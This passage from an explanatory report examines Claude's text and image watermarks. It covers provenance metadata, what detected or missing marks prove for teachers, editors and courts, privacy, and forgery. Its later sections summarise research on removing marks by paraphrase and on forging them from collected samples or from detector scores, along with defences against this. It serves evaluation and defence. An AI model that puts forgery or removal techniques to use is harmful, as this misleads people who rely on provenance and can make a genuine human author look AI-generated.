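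The Code also requires companies to try their best to preserve existing metadata marks on files that users upload. If a news photographer's camera signs a picture and an editor asks Claude to crop it, the new file should keep that record where technically feasible. The standard supports this by listing the original as a "parent" of the cropped version. Anthropic does not say in the help article what Claude does with credentials on uploaded files.

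### What a watermark in the pixels adds

OpenAI adds both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to supported images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its developer interface. The metadata can hold more detail, but the watermark may survive if the metadata is lost.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's version works. Unlike the SynthID text method, which acts while a model is choosing its words, SynthID-Image marks a finished picture. One neural network, the encoder, changes the picture in ways people should not notice, and another, the decoder, looks for the resulting signal. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it by the time of the paper.

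The encoder works on any finished picture, whether it came from an image model or a charting program, so Anthropic could in principle apply this kind of watermark to Claude's PNG and JPEG files just before signing them. Anthropic would not necessarily have to develop its own, since Gowal and colleagues also evaluated a variant that Google offers to partners. An SVG would need another solution because it has no pixels until a browser draws it.

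A screenshot of a marked sales chart would lose the credential but might keep the watermark, because the screenshot copies the pixels that contain it. Like a text watermark, an image watermark can produce false positives. Gowal and colleagues compared image watermarks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 wrong flags in a million unmarked pictures. A stronger signal survives more editing but is more likely to be visible. They add that perfect security is impossible, so a determined attacker may be able to remove or forge a mark.

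The two layers can also work together in what C2PA calls Durable Content Credentials. The watermark links a picture to its signed note, so software can find the note even after the embedded copy is lost. A third technique, fingerprinting, computes a value from the pixels and compares it with stored values. It does not change the picture, but someone has to keep a database of fingerprints, and the match is only approximate.

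## What does a detected mark prove?

A detected mark is evidence that Claude chose at least some of the words in a text. It does not show who had the ideas, how much of the work a person did or whether the content is true. A missing mark usually shows even less, since text can lack one for many reasons besides human authorship.

### From a high score to a conclusion

Anthropic says a watermark can establish only that Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point". This conclusion assumes that the score is too high to be a plausible accident, which depends on the detector's error rate. It also assumes that the pattern came from Claude, not from a forger or another model that learned it from Claude's output.

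If both assumptions hold, these questions have the following answers:

| Question | What a detected mark shows |
|---|---|
| Did Claude choose some of the words? | Probably yes |
| Did Claude write the text or heavily edit someone else's? | It could be either |
| Who supplied the ideas and the facts? | Nothing |
| Has anyone changed the text since? | Nothing |
| Is the text accurate? | Nothing |
| Who owns it, and who is legally responsible for it? | Nothing |

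Light proofreading leaves hardly any mark, so Hijazi (2026) overstated the case in *Mark my words*, an opinion piece for the higher-education company QS, by writing that proofreading, translation and original writing all get the "same stamp". For a 1,000-token text, a score of 6 standard deviations above chance would practically rule out a simple grammar check, but Claude could have written the text, translated it or reworded every sentence. An organisation needs the score, not just a yes or no, to draw even this distinction, and Anthropic has not said whether its detector reports scores.

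Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* notes that the marked words may also be only a small part of the document, such as a long quotation. Claude's mark doesn't rule out the use of other AI models either. Hijazi points out that if Claude paraphrases something Google's Gemini wrote, Gemini's mark may disappear and Claude's may take its place.

### What a missing mark means

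A negative result concerns only one company's watermark. The text could have come from another company's model, from a model running on the user's own computer or from an older Claude model. It could also be too short, too predictable or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected.

Suppose AI wrote 50 of 100 essays, and Claude wrote 15 of those 50. A detector that flags 12 of Claude's 15 and no other essays leaves 88 unflagged, of which AI wrote 38. An unflagged essay therefore still has a 43% chance of being AI-written, compared with 50% before the test.

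Someone who wants to hide their use of AI can also choose a service without a watermark. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* warns that if people treat watermark detection as the authoritative test, technically skilled users may escape suspicion more easily than they do now.

A missing mark is more informative when someone claims that Claude did write a text. If a person publishes 800 tokens of ordinary prose as an unedited answer from a current Claude model, and the claim is true, the illustrative detector should almost always find a mark. A negative result would therefore be good evidence against the claim.

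### A teacher with an essay

If a detector gave the same strong result for a student's essay, a company's press release and a lawyer's court filing, the teacher, editor and judge would each need different evidence to decide what to do.

The teacher wants to know whether the student did the thinking and followed the rules. Work from all three students Hijazi describes could test positive: one who developed every argument and asked for help with the language, one who submitted an essay generated from a short prompt, and a dyslexic student who had permission to use a language model.

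Hijazi would let a detected mark prompt an inquiry but would never treat it as proof of misconduct by itself. The inquiry should consider drafts, records of sources, version histories, the assessment rules and the student's own explanation of the work. These can show different things. A student may understand an essay that Claude wrote, so a good explanation does not show who wrote it. A version history can show that the text developed over several days, but not how well the student understands it.

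A mark is most relevant when a student has declared that they used no AI. Hijazi proposes treating unauthorised use or a false declaration as the offence, and notes that Durham already requires an AI declaration with assessed work. But a student who declared no AI use may have quoted marked text, or used a writing tool without knowing that it ran on Claude.

Duke Kunshan University's newsletter *AI × Learning* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's explainer, warned staff against treating a detected watermark as conclusive. It recommended that the university clarify its integrity rules before rumours reached students.

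Bassett (2026), in *Does ‘AI‑watermarking’ mean the party is over for cheating students?*, thought it unwise to rely on watermarks at all. Bassett is responsible for academic integrity at Charles Sturt University in Australia. The article cites a British survey in which 94% of undergraduates used AI in their assessments. If that is typical, evidence that a student used AI for something does little to separate cheating from permitted use. Bassett favours looking for evidence of learning, and the article points to guidance from Australia's higher-education regulator that includes having at least one secure task in every subject, such as an oral presentation or supervised practical work.

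### An editor with a press release

United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* calls the watermark "a provenance signal, not a truth signal". The editor cannot determine from a detected mark whether the release is accurate, whether the people it quotes approved their words or whether the company stands behind it. The mark may be there only because Claude cleaned up or translated a human draft, as Axios warned, and an unmarked release could still contain an invented quotation.

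The editor can confirm the release with the press office, check quotations with the people named and compare figures with the original documents. For a translation, the original-language version is the best evidence of what the company meant. A strong mark can reasonably prompt these checks, since language models sometimes invent details, but a careful editor would make them anyway.

The press office can prepare for such questions by keeping the human draft, the instructions it gave Claude and a record of who approved the final version. The trade site DesignRush advised agencies to make the origin of AI-assisted text part of their workflow for client projects. In the EU, the office's records could also support an exemption from visible labelling, because they document human review and editorial responsibility, which a watermark cannot show.

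### A court with a filing

What a marked filing means depends on the court's rules. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, some American judges require lawyers to disclose any AI assistance, some want them to certify that they independently verified AI-generated material, and others rely on Rule 11, the federal rule that makes lawyers answerable for what they sign.

Under a rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, a mark could be evidence against a lawyer who reported none. It cannot show whether anyone verified the content, so under the other rules the court would have to look up the cited cases and check the factual claims. Holland & Hart concluded that watermarking could become "an audit tool, but not an authorship test".

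A lawyer could also sincerely deny using Claude and be wrong, since the legal tools Harvey and Legora run on Claude, according to Mauro Messias, an attorney quoted by Holland & Hart. In *Can Your Work Survive Disclosure?*, an August newsletter from a company that sells AI to law firms, Ramirez reported finding no case of a judge running a detector on a filing.

Saved conversations with Claude would show much more about its role than a detected mark, because they record what the user asked for and what Claude wrote. A court may be able to obtain them. The law firm Proskauer describes a criminal case in which the defendant, Heppner, used a consumer version of Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy without his lawyers' involvement. In February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, he found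 that they failed at least two of the three requirements for privilege. A court might treat a lawyer's own work with a secure business tool differently. Clarion AI Law's *Generative AI, Privilege & Discovery* (2026), a memo for clients, treats access to prompts and conversations as a separate main question.

If the parties dispute the watermark itself, an American federal court would consider the Daubert factors for scientific evidence: whether others can test the method, whether it has passed peer review, its known error rate, the standards that govern its use, and its general acceptance. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, judged an open-source version of SynthID-Text and two green-list watermarks against these factors. All three met the factors for testing and peer review, failed those for error rates and standards, and partly met the one for general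 acceptance.

We can learn little about Claude from their measurements. The SynthID-Text detector gave a confident positive result for only 6 of 30 marked texts (20%), but each text was just 50 tokens long. The illustrative calculation gives a detection rate of 22% at that length, so length could explain most of the misses. The detector also wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, which is more worrying for someone accused of using AI.

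Tamim and Khan open with a courtroom scene in which a defence lawyer removes the mark from a text by paraphrasing it. They treat this as destroying the evidence, but the original document still tests positive. Removing the mark from a copy shows that a negative result is unreliable. To challenge a positive result, the lawyer would need to argue that it was a false alarm or a forgery, or that Claude had only a minor role.

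The objection about error rates does apply to Claude's watermark, because an expert witness could explain the method but could not cite a published figure for how often the detector is wrong.

### Does the mark identify the user?

Anthropic says that nobody could use the watermark or its key to recover information about a user, their organisation or their chats. This describes what researchers call a zero-bit watermark, in which a detector can only check whether the pattern is present. A multibit watermark also encodes a message, such as a user number or the time of writing.

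*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* explains one way to encode a message:

1. For each bit of the message, the software gives every candidate token a separate score of 0 or 1.
2. If the bit is 1, it keeps those scores. If the bit is 0, it swaps the zeros and ones.
3. It adds up each token's scores and favours tokens with high totals.
4. To read a bit later, the detector looks up the original scores for the tokens in the text. Mostly ones means the bit was 1, and mostly zeros means it was 0.

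A 32-bit message has about 4.3 billion possible values, enough to give every user of a very large service a different number. But when the researchers deleted 10% of the words, their method recovered only 71% of the bits. If the errors were independent, all 32 bits would be right only about once in 66,000 attempts.

A company could also identify users without encoding a message, by giving each account its own key and testing a text against every key. With a million accounts, a 1% false-positive rate per key would produce about 10,000 wrong matches for one unmarked text. To keep the risk of any wrong match at 1%, the company would need a rate of about 1 in 100 million per key. In the illustrative case, an average marked text would then need about 660 tokens to reach the threshold, instead of about 110.

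Anthropic's statement rules out both designs, but outsiders can check it only in part. The two-account comparison described earlier could miss a message that Anthropic added only for certain users. A full check would require access to the software and Anthropic's records of its keys. An independent auditor or regulator could do this, but Anthropic's help article and explainer do not mention such an audit.

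Even a zero-bit mark can reveal something private. If an employee submits a report under their own name, a positive result suggests that they used Claude, which their employer may forbid. A positive result also shows an investigator which company to ask for account records, and those records could identify an anonymous writer.

### Can someone forge the mark?

Researchers without the key have produced text that tests positive for some published watermarks. United Nations University cites work from ETH Zurich that did this more than 80% of the time, and warns that someone could make human writing look AI-generated. The university assumed that Claude probably used a green list, so the 80% figure does not directly apply to Claude's watermark.

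The risk of forgery depends on the watermark's design. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested forgeries based on collected samples of marked text. Most succeeded when the watermark computed each seed from two preceding tokens, but at most 3% did when it used three. The published SynthID-Text experiments used four, but the number for Claude's watermark is unknown. Neither of Anthropic's two articles discusses forgery.

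Forged text can contain clues that it was forged. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a forger learns the pattern better for common phrases than for rare ones. The mark's strength in forged text should therefore vary with how common the phrases are, in a way that it does not in genuine text. Their main tests used green-list watermarks and wrongly labelled about 1% of genuine text as forged. With 3,000 tokens, they caught at least 91% of forgeries in every setting. With 500 tokens, they caught between 16% and 62%, so a single student essay might be too short. The tests also cannot detect forgeries made with a stolen key.

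Milis and colleagues found that a public detector helped forgers considerably if it revealed detailed scores, but left their success at chance level if it gave only a yes or no. This weakens the case for keeping every detector private, although yes-or-no results did help people remove a mark with slightly less editing.

They also proposed splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing only one. A forger who relies on the public detector strengthens the public half of the mark much more than the private half, and the provider can detect the imbalance. This check caught most of the strongest forgeries, and the approach also worked with a version of SynthID-Text. But when the public detector showed a score for every token, forgers who anticipated the check got up to 45% of texts past it.

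Someone can also misuse a genuine mark. Because the watermark survives light editing, a person could change a few words in one of Claude's answers to make it defamatory, and the altered text might still test positive. Two defensive designs address this:

- *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* combines a robust mark with a fragile one. If the robust mark survives and the fragile one does not, someone has probably edited the text.
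- *DualGuard* (2025) uses different patterns for harmless and harmful content. If someone turns a harmless answer into a harmful one, the text carries the wrong pattern for its new content.

A mark could even appear in text Claude didn't write without anyone intending to deceive. Hijazi notes that a model trained on watermarked text may pick up traces of the pattern, which researchers call radioactivity. Another company's model trained on Claude's text could, in principle, write text in which a detector finds Claude's watermark.

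Anyone investigating any of these possibilities in a disputed text would need Anthropic's secret key. A person who says a mark is forged would therefore depend on Anthropic to examine the text, and the company has not said whether it has a test for forgeries or a procedure for such disputes.
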